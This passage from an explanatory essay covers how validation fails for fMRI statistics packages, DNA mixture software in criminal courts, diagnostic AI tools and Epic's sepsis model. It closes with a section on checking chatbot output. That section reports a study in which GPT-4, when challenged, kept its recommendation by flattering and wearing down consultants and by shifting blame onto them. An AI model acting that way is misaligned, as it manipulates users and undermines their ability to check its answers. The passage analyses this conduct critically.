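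The right minimum cluster size depends on how closely the noise in one voxel resembles the noise in its neighbours. Nearby voxels have similar noise, so the 100 lucky voxels tend to clump. If the noise in each voxel were independent, they would be scattered, and a cluster of ten would be strong evidence of something real. To set the minimum, software designers had to describe mathematically how quickly the resemblance fades with distance. If it fades more slowly than they assumed, noise alone will produce clusters big enough to count as discoveries.

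Researchers had used these methods for about two decades, and thousands of papers that relied on them had passed peer review. Developers had tested the methods, but mostly on simulated data. A programmer simulating brain noise has to choose its statistical properties, and the natural choice is to use those the method already assumes. A method will usually pass a test that shares its assumptions. Passing confirms that the code carries out the mathematics correctly, which is verification, but it gives very little information about real brains.

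Eklund, Nichols and Knutsson ran a different test in *Cluster failure* (*Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, 2016). They took scans that other laboratories had made public, of 499 healthy people lying in a scanner with no task to do, and analysed them with invented timings as if the people had been performing a task. They also compared groups drawn at random, which had no real difference between them. Anything the software detected was therefore a false positive. The team repeated this nearly three million times with varying settings in the three most common packages, SPM, FSL and AFNI.

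An analysis with a nominal 5% error rate should have found something in about one run in twenty, but cluster-based analyses did so in 70% of runs with the worst combination of package and settings. Analyses with a first threshold of one in a hundred for each voxel did badly. Those with a threshold of one in a thousand came much closer to 5%, though they often still exceeded it. Tests that judged each voxel separately stayed at or below 5%, as did a permutation test when it compared two groups. The permutation test shuffles the group labels many times to see how large a cluster chance produces in the actual data, so it doesn't need a formula for the noise.

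The team traced most of the problem to two assumptions. The similarity between voxels faded more slowly with distance than the standard formula assumed, and the software treated noise as equally smooth throughout the brain, when it was smoother in some parts than in others.

They also found an ordinary bug in AFNI. For 15 years, its program for calculating the minimum cluster size had searched a smaller image than it should have. Fewer clusters appear by chance in a smaller image, so the program set the minimum too low. AFNI's developers fixed the bug in 2015, before the paper appeared. The bug was in one package and all three had inflated error rates, so it wasn't the main story, though many news reports treated it that way. The AFNI team, led by Robert Cox, replied that correcting it made only a modest difference to their results. They then changed the program to allow for noise that fades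 more slowly.

The claim that attracted the most attention was also the weakest. In the paper's significance statement, the team wrote that the results called into question the validity of some 40,000 fMRI studies, roughly the whole literature. A few weeks later, the journal corrected the statement, replacing the figure with "a number of" studies and limiting the concern to weakly significant results. Nichols separately estimated that about 3,500 papers had used cluster analysis with the lenient threshold, and that about 13,000 had made no correction for multiple comparisons at all, a more basic problem that did not depend on any fault in the software.

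Guillaume Flandin and Karl Friston, who work on SPM, defended the package, reporting that its method controls errors properly when researchers use the stricter threshold and meet its other assumptions. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that the mathematics is wrong, but it is less reassuring to someone reading a paper from a laboratory that used the lenient threshold, which the packages also permitted. In *Cluster failure revisited* (2019), the original team addressed further criticisms, including doubts about the invented task timings. They found that cleaning the data more thoroughly removed the excess errors from one troublesome kind of test. They kept their main conclusion and estimated that at least 10% of fMRI studies had used the most problematic method.

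A false-positive rate of 70% means that the software finds at least one cluster in 70% of analyses where there is no real effect, not that 70% of findings are false. Many experiments do have a real effect, and nearly any method will detect a large, strong response. The results most at risk are faint clusters that only just passed, and readers often can't tell from the published paper alone whether a given cluster is one of them.

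The error surfaced because laboratories had started sharing scans and computing had become cheap enough to run millions of analyses. Four years earlier, Eklund and colleagues had already analysed 1,484 resting scans with SPM and found significant "activity" in 1% to 70% of them, depending on the settings. People who used the software every day would have struggled to notice the problem, because a spurious cluster looks like a result and someone who expected activity in that region can usually explain it. In Anthony's terms, researchers were validating each analysis by asking whether the finding made sense, a test that noise passes if it appears in a plausible place.

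### Software that weighs mixed DNA

A gun that several people have handled may carry DNA from all of them. A laboratory measures the sample at a set of locations in the DNA where people commonly differ, and the results appear as a series of peaks. The peaks are easy to read when the DNA comes from one person, but with three people they overlap, and those of someone who left only a few cells may be missing. Analysts used to interpret such mixtures largely by judgement. Many laboratories now use probabilistic genotyping software, which calculates how well each of many combinations of possible contributors explains the peaks. The best known programs are STRmix, developed in New Zealand and Australia, and TrueAllele, from the American company Cybergenetics.

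The software reports a likelihood ratio. Suppose it calculates that the observed peaks would arise one time in 1,000 if the suspect and a stranger had left the DNA, and one time in 1,000,000 if two strangers had. The first probability is 1,000 times the second, so the likelihood ratio is 1,000, which supports the explanation that the suspect contributed. A ratio below 1 would support the explanation that two strangers did.

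If the software is well calibrated, up to one in 1,000 people who left no DNA on the gun could score that high by chance. In a city of a million, that is as many as a thousand people. So the number does not mean there is a one in 1,000 chance that the suspect is innocent. It measures how much the sample should change an opinion based on the other evidence. Even if the suspect did leave the DNA, they may have done so innocently.

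No instrument can measure the correct likelihood ratio for a crime-scene sample, just as none can measure the value of a private company. But a laboratory can make mixtures from volunteers whose DNA it knows. These mixtures are the core of an internal validation, in which the laboratory tests the software with its own chemicals, equipment and settings before using it on cases. Analysts vary the number of people and the share each contributes, and check that true contributors get high ratios and everyone else gets low ones. They can also test calibration. If they compare 10,000 non-contributors with a mixture, no more than about ten should get a ratio of 1,000 or above.

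This is much better evidence than the other two cases had. It uses real samples with known answers, and a laboratory that does it well learns where the software starts to perform poorly. But it covers only the kinds of mixture that the laboratory made. An analyst can prepare a two-person mixture in equal parts and a three-person mixture in which one person supplied a fifth, and then receive a sample with badly degraded traces from five people, two of them brothers. The software also often reports ratios in the millions or billions. Checking directly that a ratio of a billion is calibrated would take comparisons with billions of non-contributors, so at that level the laboratory is trusting the model to extrapolate.

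*Forensic Science in Criminal Courts* (2016), a report by the US President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology, concluded that the published evidence supported these programs for mixtures of up to three people, provided that the smallest contributor supplied at least 20% of the DNA and the sample was large enough. The council said that too few studies, especially by people independent of the developers, had tested the programs beyond this range, and it expected the range to widen.

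The developers responded with *Internal validation of STRmix* (Bright and colleagues, 2018), which pooled results from 31 laboratories that had tested the software on 2,825 mixtures of three to six people. Ratios for both true contributors and others became less informative as the number of contributors rose and the amount of DNA fell. Sound software should behave this way, because a poorer sample should yield a weaker conclusion. The study answers much of the advisers' objection about range, but less of their objection about independence, because people who develop STRmix led it.

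*DNA Mixture Interpretation* (2021), a draft review of the field by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), concluded that there was not enough publicly available data for an outsider to assess how reliable the methods were. Laboratories had carried out many validations but often published only summaries. The two positions are compatible, because a laboratory may have excellent grounds for trusting its software within a certain range while a defence lawyer cannot find out whether a client's sample falls inside it.

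In *United States v. Gissantaner*, whether a jury would hear the evidence depended on the range. Police in Michigan had found a gun with DNA from three people on it, and analysts thought that one of them had supplied only 7% of the DNA. STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of 49 million in favour of that person being Daniel Gissantaner, who was not allowed to own a gun. A federal judge excluded the result as unreliable. In 2021, an appeals court reversed her decision because the software had been tested extensively and was widely accepted among laboratories. The 7% share was well below the advisers' 20% threshold. Later validation studies had also tested shares below 20%, so it is hard to call this use untested, but the advisers would have been right to ask how many of the tested mixtures resembled this one.

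#### Faults in the code

Validation with known mixtures tests whether a program's output is accurate overall, so it can miss a coding fault that matters only in unusual samples. In 2015, authorities in Queensland disclosed that a fault in STRmix had affected the likelihood ratios in 60 criminal cases. The developers said the effects had been small, and they publish a list of known faults. The list is to their credit, but it also shows that a program can go through validation in many laboratories and still contain mistakes.

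New York's experience was worse. The city's Office of Chief Medical Examiner wrote its own program, the Forensic Statistical Tool (FST), validated it, got a state commission's approval and used it in more than 1,300 criminal cases. For years, courts refused defence requests to examine the code. In 2016, a federal judge let a defence expert, Nathaniel Adams, read it. He found an undisclosed function that, in some circumstances, dropped one of the tested locations from the calculation.

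In *The Right To Confront Your Accusers*, Matthews and colleagues (2019) measured the function's effect by running FST on samples from the office's validation study. The function dropped data in 104 of 439 samples, or nearly a quarter. For people whose DNA was not in the sample, it tended to push the result towards including them. The office, which had by then replaced FST with STRmix, defended the program as scientifically sound. Even if the average effect was small, as the office's defence implies, the function could still matter to a defendant whose sample it affected.

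Mark Perlin, who founded Cybergenetics, maintained that validation studies show whether TrueAllele works and that reading its source code would not. He also said that the program had about 170,000 lines and that reading it at ten lines an hour would take eight and a half years. Some courts, including one in California, had accepted that the code was a trade secret, but in 2021 a New Jersey appeals court ordered the company, in *State v. Pickett*, to let defence experts examine it under a protective order.

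Perlin has a point about the limits of reading code. Someone who read every line of the fMRI packages could have confirmed that they implemented the noise formula correctly, but not that the noise in brain scans fits that formula. But FST is a strong counterexample to the idea that validation makes reading code unnecessary. Adams didn't need eight years to review its code, and he found something that the people relying on FST had not learned from the office's validation.

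#### Two programs and one sample

Two DNA analysis programs can both pass validation and still disagree. In 2016, prosecutors in upstate New York tried Oral Hillary for the murder of a 12-year-old boy, Garrett Phillips. TrueAllele gave no useful support for the claim that Hillary's DNA was under the boy's fingernails, while STRmix gave a likelihood ratio of about 300,000 in favour of it. The judge excluded the STRmix result because the laboratory that had produced the data had not internally validated the software, and he later acquitted Hillary.

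In *Uncertainty in probabilistic genotyping of low template DNA* (2023), William Thompson analyzed a later disagreement between STRmix and TrueAllele, location by location. The sample came from a federal criminal case, and both programs indicated that the defendant had not contributed to it. STRmix put the likelihood ratio for that conclusion at 24. TrueAllele put it between 1.2 million and 16.7 million, depending on the population used for comparison. TrueAllele's lowest figure is 50,000 times STRmix's. Thompson traced the gap to many modest choices, including how high a peak has to be before the software counts it, the estimate of how much DNA each person supplied, and a special procedure that TrueAllele applied at some locations.

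A developer can fairly answer that there is no true likelihood ratio, because each number depends on a model, and two careful statisticians with different models will get different answers. The two programs also agreed about the direction, which is often what a jury cares about. But jurors hear one number, usually without learning that another validated program would have produced a very different one. Other evidence could readily outweigh a ratio of 24, but very little could outweigh one of 16.7 million. Both programs can pass the same tests on volunteers' DNA and still differ on a faint sample, because many different models can meet the requirement of giving high ratios to contributors and low ones to everyone else.

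By 2025, the argument in the US had widened from DNA software to machine output in general. That August, the federal judiciary's rules committee published a proposed Rule 707 for comment. It would hold machine-generated evidence offered without an expert to the same reliability standard as expert testimony. The proposal would probably change little for DNA software, because an analyst normally testifies about the results. It also leaves open how much an analyst must understand about a program to vouch for its result.

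### Wrong formula, false assumption, untested use

JPMorgan's spreadsheet, the AFNI program that searched too small an image, and STRmix in the Queensland cases all calculated something other than what their designers had specified. These are failures of verification, and they are the easiest to fix once someone looks in the right place. A reviewer who typed in 100 and 110 and expected 9.5% would have found the wrong formula in JPMorgan's spreadsheet in a minute. It helps if the reviewer works out the expected answer without using the tool.

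The main fault in the brain-imaging packages was a false assumption about noise in real data. The code worked as its designers intended, so reading it more carefully would not have revealed the fault, and neither would simulations built on the same assumption. Eklund and colleagues found it by running the software on real data for which they already knew the right answer.

The greatest risk with DNA software is that it will be used outside the range in which it was tested. The formula may be right and the assumptions may hold for every mixture a laboratory has prepared, but the next sample may be unlike any of them. No single test run in advance can rule this out, so someone has to compare each new case with those in the validation study. That person needs access to the study and has to know which differences matter. Hospitals face the same problem when a medical AI tool that did well elsewhere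 fails on their own patients.

FST shows that the categories can overlap. The function that dropped data did what the office's programmers intended, so it was not a bug in the narrow sense. Whether it counts as a wrong formula or a bug depends on whether the specification is what the programmers intended or the method the office had described to everyone else. The invented valuation tool is similarly ambiguous, because the one expensive peer both breaks the assumption that the companies are alike and puts the tool outside the range where the choice of average hardly matters.

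A check that finds one of these errors well can be nearly useless against another, so passing many checks may be less reassuring than it looks. JPMorgan's reviewers examined the method, but the error was in a spreadsheet cell. Imaging researchers had correct code but a mistaken description of noise. A professional who hears that a tool "has been validated" needs to know which errors the validation could have caught.

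We can't tell from these cases how often such errors occur, because they are famous for tools that failed and were found out. Many other risk models, imaging methods and forensic programs may have passed similar checks and been adequate. The cases also leave out errors that nobody has found, so the true rate could be lower or higher than the headlines suggest. To estimate it, researchers would need to pick approved tools at random and test each one against known answers. Eklund and colleagues ran such tests on three packages, but they already had reason to doubt those packages.

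## What does an accuracy score tell a hospital?

A hospital choosing a diagnostic AI tool seems better placed than JPMorgan's reviewers were, because developers routinely test these tools against reference answers and publish the accuracy score. But those answers often come from a doctor, who may be wrong.

### How a diagnostic tool gets its score

To build a tool that looks for breast cancer, a developer collects thousands of mammograms and labels each one "cancer" or "no cancer". These labels are the ground truth. The tool learns from most of the mammograms, and the developer keeps the rest for testing. For each test mammogram, the tool produces a number, which should be higher when cancer is more likely.

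Developers usually summarise the results as an AUC (area under the curve), which measures how well the tool ranks patients with cancer above those without it. Suppose the test set has five patients. The tool gives patient A 90, B 70, C 60, D 40 and E 20, and according to the labels A and C have cancer. Pairing each patient who has cancer with each one who doesn't gives six pairs. The patient with cancer scores higher in every pair except C and B, so the AUC is five sixths, or about 0.83. Tossing a coin would get about half the pairs right, which is why 0.5 counts as chance.

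The AUC depends only on the order of the scores. Dividing all five scores by ten would leave it at 0.83, so a doctor can't use it to judge whether a 70 means a 70% chance of cancer. The AUC also doesn't depend on the cutoff the hospital chooses for recalling patients. A hospital that recalls everyone above 50 finds both cancers but worries B unnecessarily, while one that recalls everyone above 80 spares B the worry but misses C's cancer.

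The AUC also leaves out how common the disease is, which strongly affects how many of the alarms are right. Suppose a tool flags 80% of sick patients and 10% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients of whom half are sick, it raises 450 alarms and 400 of them are right. If only 10 of the 1,000 are sick, it raises 107 alarms and 8 are right. The tool ranks patients equally well in both groups. For this reason, *Transforming sepsis management* (2025), a review of AI for detecting sepsis, argues that hospitals also need to know the tool's sensitivity (the share of sick patients it flags) and positive predictive value (the share of flagged patients who are sick) at the threshold they will use.

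All of these figures depend on the labels. In the five-patient example, suppose the radiologist had labelled B as having cancer and C as not having it. The tool's numbers would be the same, but every pair would now count as correctly ordered, and the AUC would be a perfect 1.0. If a biopsy later showed that C had cancer and B did not, the tool would have scored higher because it made the same mistake as the radiologist.

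### Five tools in one radiology department

*Is AI Ground Truth Really True?* (Lebovitz, Levina and Lifshitz-Assaf, 2021) follows 23 hospital managers who gradually discovered this problem. The managers were physicians, and most still read scans themselves. The researchers spent 11 months of 2019 in the radiology department of a large US hospital, which they call Urbanside, while it considered five AI tools. They sat in on 31 evaluation meetings and conducted 22 interviews.

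The managers began with the published scores. Radiologists have been trained to judge new equipment by its AUC since long before AI, so a high AUC had considerable legitimacy in the department. Next they asked who had labelled the cases. One manager, Nadia, said she would trust a bone-age tool more if its labels came from paediatric radiologists who had done thousands of readings than if they came from newly trained college students. Her question is sensible, but it is about the labellers' credentials, not whether their labels were right.

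| Tool and task | Published score | Developers' labels | Labels in Urbanside's pilot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brain tumour: outlines three regions of a tumour on MRI | 0.79, 0.84 and 0.91 | Outlines by one of four experts, which a neuroradiologist revised and approved | Outlines by one senior neuroradiologist |
| Bone age: estimates skeletal age from a hand X-ray | 0.989 for matching experts within 12 months | Average of three paediatric radiologists | Average of two paediatric radiologists |
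| Chest triage: moves urgent X-rays up the queue | 0.85 to 0.97 across 14 diseases | Diagnoses by four radiologists | Consensus of two senior chest radiologists |
| Mammogram: marks likely cancers | 0.93 | Biopsies within 120 days | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |
| Breast ultrasound: classifies a lesion that a doctor has marked | 0.88 | Pathology, or a diagnosis at one-year follow-up | Mostly one radiologist's judgement |

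The brain-tumour figures use a related measure that is better suited to scoring outlines than the AUC. Both breast tools had reportedly scored higher than radiologists, the mammogram tool by 0.11 and the ultrasound tool by about 0.05.

The managers then ran pilots on Urbanside's own cases, and all five tools disappointed them. Looking at one of the brain-tumour tool's outlines, a manager named Vivian complained, "It takes half the scalp with it." Lebovitz and colleagues describe such reactions but give no scores for the pilots, so readers can't tell how far each tool fell short.

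To find an explanation, the managers compared the tools' methods with their own. The ultrasound tool used two cropped images and no patient history. The bone-age tool might have been trained on different standards from those Urbanside's radiologists had been taught. In the mammogram study, the radiologists had read each image without the patient's earlier ones, because the developers wanted them to have the same information as the software. At Urbanside, skipping the earlier images would have amounted to malpractice. A tool that outperforms radiologists without those images may not do so in ordinary practice.

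Eventually the managers examined their own labels. They projected an expert's outline of a brain tumour, found patches that worried them, and disagreed at length about how each of them would have drawn it. The field had several accepted ways to outline a tumour, which gave different results. Nadia had the same doubt about bone age, where radiologists disagree with one another and sometimes with their own earlier readings. "I have no idea how good we are," she said of the experts. According to research cited in the paper, between 10% and 20% of radiology cases involve a diagnostic error.

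If a radiologist labels 100 scans and gets 90 right, a tool that makes no mistakes will score only 90% against those labels, while a tool that copies the radiologist, mistakes included, will score 100%. Beyond a certain point, a higher score may only mean that the tool imitates the labeller more closely.

Radiologists know that they make mistakes, so they compare a scan with older ones, order another kind of image or phone a colleague. Lebovitz and colleagues call this "know-how" and contrast it with "know-what", the conclusion that a radiologist writes down. The label records only the conclusion, so it looks the same whether the radiologist was certain or nearly chose the opposite answer.

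This argument fits the brain, bone-age and chest tools well, but it is less convincing for the two breast tools, whose developers had mostly used biopsies and pathology. The hospital's pilot of those tools relied mainly on one radiologist's opinion, so when tool and radiologist disagreed, the tool may have been right. A manager named Stella said the mammogram model had been wrong in many cases and the radiologist in many others. Another manager pointed out that it takes at least a year to learn whether a patient cleared by a tool really had no cancer, but the pilot's follow-up lasted three months. A local test can therefore be weaker than the published one, even though it uses the right patients.

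Three of the tools moved forward anyway, and they were the three whose labels rested entirely on expert opinion. The managers had stopped asking which tool was most accurate and were asking what the consequences of a mistake would be. The chest tool only reordered a queue, and radiologists would still read every X-ray in full, so false alarms were tolerable as long as it missed no urgent cases. Vivian thought the existing way of measuring brain tumours was so bad that almost anything would improve on it. The breast tools offered no such clear benefit, and the ultrasound tool slowed people down because they had to draw two boxes around every lesion. Reasoning from the consequences of errors seems sound to methodical buyers, but it was not the only factor. One manager noted that the department chair had already approved the chest tool, and said that as long as it was efficient "there's no questioning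 it".

### Predicting what doctors already suspect

Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but the condition is hard to recognise as it develops. More than half of US hospitals use record-keeping software from Epic Systems. In 2018 the company released a model that calculates each patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. Epic's information sheet listed the model's AUC as between 0.76 and 0.83.

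In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues tested the model on 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 patients at Michigan Medicine and found an AUC of 0.63. At the alert threshold they examined, the model raised an alarm in 6,971 stays, or 18%. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 stays, of which the model caught 843 and missed 1,709, or 67%. About one alarm in eight was therefore correct. Only 183 of the patients it identified had not received timely antibiotics, and these were the patients an alarm could have helped most.

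Most of the gap between 0.63 and Epic's figures came from the labels. Karandeep Singh, who co-wrote the study, explained in the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* that Epic had identified sepsis from billing codes, which hospitals and departments apply differently. Epic had also timed its onset by when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. The Michigan team used a definition closer to that of Medicare and the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, and discarded scores the model produced after a clinician had acted.

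Singh said that the two sides differed about what counts as sepsis and when it begins. He did not accuse Epic of miscalculating. Epic's figures may have accurately measured how well the model predicted sepsis that doctors would recognise and bill for, but hospitals wanted to know about sepsis that doctors had not yet noticed. Jercich reports in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* that Epic developed the model on about 405,000 patient encounters. Even ten times as many would not have closed this gap if they were labelled the same way.

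A later study, reported in the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024), suggests how the model could have a respectable AUC and still give doctors very little information. The model did no better than a coin toss when researchers used only data from before patients had received tests or treatment for sepsis. Its inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who prescribes them probably suspects an infection already, so a higher risk score afterwards partly reflects the doctor's own suspicion.

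Epic disputed the 2021 findings. According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, the company said the analysis ignored the tuning hospitals must do before using the model. It also called the alert threshold rather low, suitable for a team that wanted to "cast a wide net". A higher threshold would have produced fewer alarms, but it would have missed at least as many of the septic patients. The AUC covers every possible threshold, so changing the threshold could not have raised it above 0.63.

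The point about tuning is stronger, because results varied widely between hospitals. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) reports AUCs for the original model from 0.47, slightly worse than chance, to 0.83, the top of Epic's own range. The model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, according to the University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors*. A hospital that relied on the Michigan result could have been as badly misled about its own patients as one that relied on the information sheet.

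### Testing on the hospital's own patients

Epic released a second version of its sepsis model in 2022. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (2026) describes the main changes. The first version used the same fixed weights at every hospital, whereas the second is trained on each hospital's own data. That training also identifies sepsis cases using Sepsis-3, an international clinical definition, instead of billing codes.

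The best evidence on this version comes from *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026). Four US health systems tuned the model on their past patients, switched it on, and recorded its scores in real time over a total of 227,091 hospital encounters. The old model kept running in the background without alerting anyone, so the researchers could compare the two on the same patients. The new version had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. It also did fairly well on the harder test of detecting sepsis before clinicians showed any sign of suspecting it, with AUCs from 0.80 to 0.90.

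The failures of 2021 are therefore a poor guide to the current version. They still matter to hospitals that use the original. Epic reported in August 2025 that more than 100 organisations were using it.

The four sites also show why a hospital can't simply rely on another's results. To catch 60% of sepsis cases, the University of Michigan had to set the alarm at a score of 14, while Emory Healthcare in Georgia could set it at 37. With Emory's setting, Michigan would have caught fewer than 60%. MetroHealth in Cleveland had the highest AUC, 0.92, but only 20% of the patients flagged there had sepsis, compared with 26% at Oregon Health & Science University, where the AUC was 0.85. The share was higher in Oregon because sepsis was more than three times as common among its patients, and the AUC doesn't take prevalence into account.

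Even the improved model produces many false alarms. Wong and colleagues estimated that staff would have to handle or silence between 21 and 35 alerts for each case of sepsis that developed within the next 12 hours. Suppressing repeat alerts for eight hours reduces the number of alerts but doesn't make the remaining alerts more accurate. The published AUCs also omit some of the sickest arrivals. Epic advises against relying on scores from the first hour if no blood count is available, so the researchers excluded patients who developed sepsis in that hour and had no blood count. This removed 30% of sepsis cases at Michigan.

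The labels are better than billing codes, but they still depend partly on what doctors do. To count as septic in this study, a patient needed a laboratory culture, at least two doses of antibiotics and signs of organ failure. If the model correctly flagged someone whom every doctor overlooked, that would count as a false alarm. The opposite error can also happen, because an alert may prompt a doctor to order the culture and antibiotics that turn the patient into a recorded case. The researchers acknowledged this and found that sepsis rates had not risen after the new model came in, which is some reassurance. They would have preferred to run both versions silently before using either, but the hospitals were relying on the alerts to care for patients.

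This is a much more demanding test than most tools seem to get. Wong and colleagues write that health systems commonly introduce sepsis tools without validating them internally, and recommend that every hospital adopting the new version check it locally. Their study measured predictions, not deaths, so it can't show whether the alerts save lives.

Regulators see evidence from before a tool reaches most of its users. When Lebovitz and colleagues were at Urbanside in 2019, the makers of radiology tools submitted a "frozen" model to US regulators and needed further approval for any change. The managers found the filings useful. The one for the breast ultrasound tool included a table of the physicians who took part in its validation study. But such a filing describes how one version performed on other hospitals' patients. A model that each hospital tunes for itself, such as Epic's second version,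 differs slightly from site to site, so evidence from before the tuning can't establish how well it works at any of them.

### What radiologists do with a result they can't explain

Even if a hospital correctly establishes that a tool has an AUC of 0.92 on its own patients, a radiologist looking at one scan still has to decide whether the tool is right about that scan. Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina also studied that decision at Urbanside, for *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments* (2022). They watched 40 radiologists make more than 1,000 diagnoses over ten months and conducted 33 interviews. One group of radiologists looked for lung cancer, another looked for breast cancer, and the third assessed bone age in children whose growth had raised concern.

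The radiologists in all three groups had an AI tool and were supposed to form their own opinion before opening its result. This protects them from starting with a finished analysis, as the senior bankers did. In every group, the tool's result differed from the radiologist's opinion more often than not, and it never came with a reason. Only the radiologists in the lung group regularly combined the tool's results with their own judgement.

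The lung radiologists looked for nodules on CT scans, which show the chest as a stack of thin slices. Nodules are small round growths that may be cancerous, and they look much like blood vessels cut across. When the tool circled a spot the radiologists had passed over, they zoomed in and scrolled through the slices above and below it. A spot that continues from slice to slice is probably a vessel, and one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. They also changed the contrast to judge the spot's density and opened older scans to see whether it had grown. Lebovitz and colleagues call these checks "AI interrogation practices", meaning ways of relating a tool's output to what the expert already knows.

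One radiologist, Dr. T, found that the tool had marked three spots he hadn't. He checked each one, rejected one and added the other two to his report. Another radiologist examined two marks and decided they were bits of bone, which can resemble nodules. These checks took extra time from people who were already overstretched, though the researchers don't say how many minutes. The lung group thought the time was well spent. When the tool went down one afternoon, Dr. V messaged the technician, then telephoned, worked on another case while she waited, and finally, reluctantly, wrote her report without the tool.

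The breast radiologists had far less time. Each assessed more than 100 patients on a typical day, at under three minutes a case, so one extra minute per patient would have added more than an hour and a half. Their tool put a small shape on the mammogram wherever it detected a likely cancer, and it often marked scars or harmless calcium deposits that they had already dismissed. After years of this, they tended to glance at the marks and move on. One said that the tool was better than she was at detecting tiny deposits, but also marked many that didn't matter.

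Radiologists had too little evidence to check the tool's bone age estimates. A radiologist compares one X-ray of a child's hand with a textbook of standard images for ages a year apart. The tool gave answers such as 11 years and 8 months, and nobody could work out how it reached that precision. When Dr. D judged a boy's bone age to be between 8 and 9 and the tool estimated nearly 10, she could only look again at the same X-ray and textbook, and she kept her original answer. Software could highlight which parts of the hand had most influenced the tool's estimate, but the hospital had not installed it.

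Published studies had found that the bone-age tool agreed with radiologists in over 95% of cases, yet at Urbanside the two roughly agreed in only about a third. Both figures can be right, because the published one measured agreement on whether a child's bone age was normal or abnormal, while the radiologists at Urbanside compared the ages themselves. The normal range is wide, so a radiologist's estimate of 8 years and the tool's estimate of nearly 10 may both count as normal.

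Lebovitz and colleagues say that the breast and bone-age groups either ignored the tool or accepted its results without much reflection, although nearly all the cases they describe are of experts ignoring it. They suggest that whether experts question a tool's results depends on how much time they have, how much their other equipment can show them, and whether the tool reduces their uncertainty. These explanations are plausible, but the three groups differed in all of these respects, so the study can't separate their effects.

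It also can't show that the lung group made better diagnoses. Nobody followed the patients long enough to find out, and ignoring a tool that marks a lot of harmless tissue may be the right policy. A group that regularly accepts a tool's suggestions could also adopt its errors, a risk that experiments on automation bias test directly. The lung radiologists did have a way to catch some of those errors. They knew no more about the algorithm than their colleagues, but they could check its output against slices and older scans that were evidence in their own right.

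A leader of AI research at Urbanside thought that users needed no explanations as long as they could see that a tool performed well, and some philosophers defend the same view. The radiologists evidently wanted more, since all three groups used tools with good published results and none simply deferred to the tools. A manager looking at click records could easily have missed the difference between the groups, because radiologists in every department opened the AI results, including in the two where the results rarely changed a diagnosis.

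## How do professionals check the output of generative AI?

The lung radiologists at Urbanside who doubted a tool's mark could scroll through the neighbouring slices of the scan. A lawyer who doubts a paragraph from a chatbot has nothing similar to look at, and the quickest check is to ask the chatbot whether it is sure. That check is weak because of how the chatbot generates text.

Generative AI means systems, such as ChatGPT and Claude, that produce new text or images on request. A language model builds text in small pieces. At each step it assigns a probability to every piece that could come next, and the software usually picks one partly at random, favouring the likelier ones, so the same request can produce different answers. The invented valuation tool always produces $500 million from the same five multiples, but a chatbot might use their mean on Monday and their median on Tuesday,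 which would lower the company's valuation by $100 million.

This makes testing harder. A reviewer who types 100 and 110 into a spreadsheet formula learns something about every later use of that formula, but one good answer from a chatbot is much weaker evidence about the next. A hospital can test a sepsis model on thousands of patients because the model answers a single question. Professionals ask chatbots many different questions, many of which nobody has asked before. Testing a chatbot on a thousand other questions would give an average error rate, but the user would still have to check whether today's answer was wrong.

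Chatbots can also generate explanations of their answers, which the valuation tool and the bone-age tool could not. But a chatbot generates an explanation the same way it generates an answer, so the explanation can be clear and reasonable without describing how the answer was produced.

### What happens when consultants push back

Steven Randazzo, Kate Kellogg, Hila Lifshitz (who also worked on the Urbanside studies) and colleagues recorded what happened when management consultants challenged a language model. The study followed 72 employees of Boston Consulting Group (BCG), according to Walsh's *How generative AI 'persuasion bombs' users*. The consultants used GPT-4 to analyse a fictitious company's clothing brands and recommend one for investment. The researchers logged 4,339 prompts and categorised the tactics in GPT-4's replies, so the evidence comes from records of the conversations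 rather than participants' memories.

The consultants checked facts, pointed out inconsistencies and proposed alternatives, according to a consultant's summary of the study, published on the site State of AI. When first challenged, GPT-4 added more statistics and analysis to support its original recommendation. If a consultant persisted, its replies became apologetic and flattering but kept the recommendation. After further challenges, it used a wider mix of appeals to credibility, logic and rapport. In one reply, GPT-4 apologised for the confusion and then suggested that the consultant had not supplied any financial data. The researchers call this pattern "persuasion bombing".

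Challenging a chatbot's answers reveals little if it stands by right and wrong answers about equally often. Suppose a chatbot answers 100 questions, 80 of them correctly, and the user challenges every answer. It stands by 72 of the 80 correct answers and 17 of the 20 wrong ones. A user who accepts only the answers it stands by will accept 89, of which 72, or 81%, are correct, compared with 80% before the challenges. Challenges would be no more informative if the chatbot were sycophantic and gave way whenever a user objected.

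*LLMs Are Manipulating Users with Rhetorical Tricks* (Stackpole, 2026) gives the number of consultants in the study as 244, not 72. Both figures could be right if 244 people did the task and only 72 of them challenged the output, which would mean that most never pushed back, but this is a guess. Downes, a blogger who commented on the work, objected that the researchers had studied a model from 2023, and he doubted that their task had a correct answer. He added that a business student might also defend an approach against a professor's judgement.

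The first objection is a good reason not to assume that current chatbots argue in the same way. The second matters less than it seems, because even if two brands were equally good investments, a consultant would learn little about whether the analysis was sound from a reply that praised the question and repeated the conclusion.

I think a more serious gap is between what GPT-4 wrote and what the consultants came to believe. The researchers classified the rhetoric in its replies, but rhetoric does not always persuade. Randazzo describes users who accept the model's output after it persuades them or wears them down. To find out how often that happens, researchers could randomly assign consultants to check an answer either inside the chat or against the company's documents, then compare their final recommendations. Kellogg and her colleagues already advise checking facts outside the chat and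 suggest using other AI systems as critics.

### What workers say about their own checking

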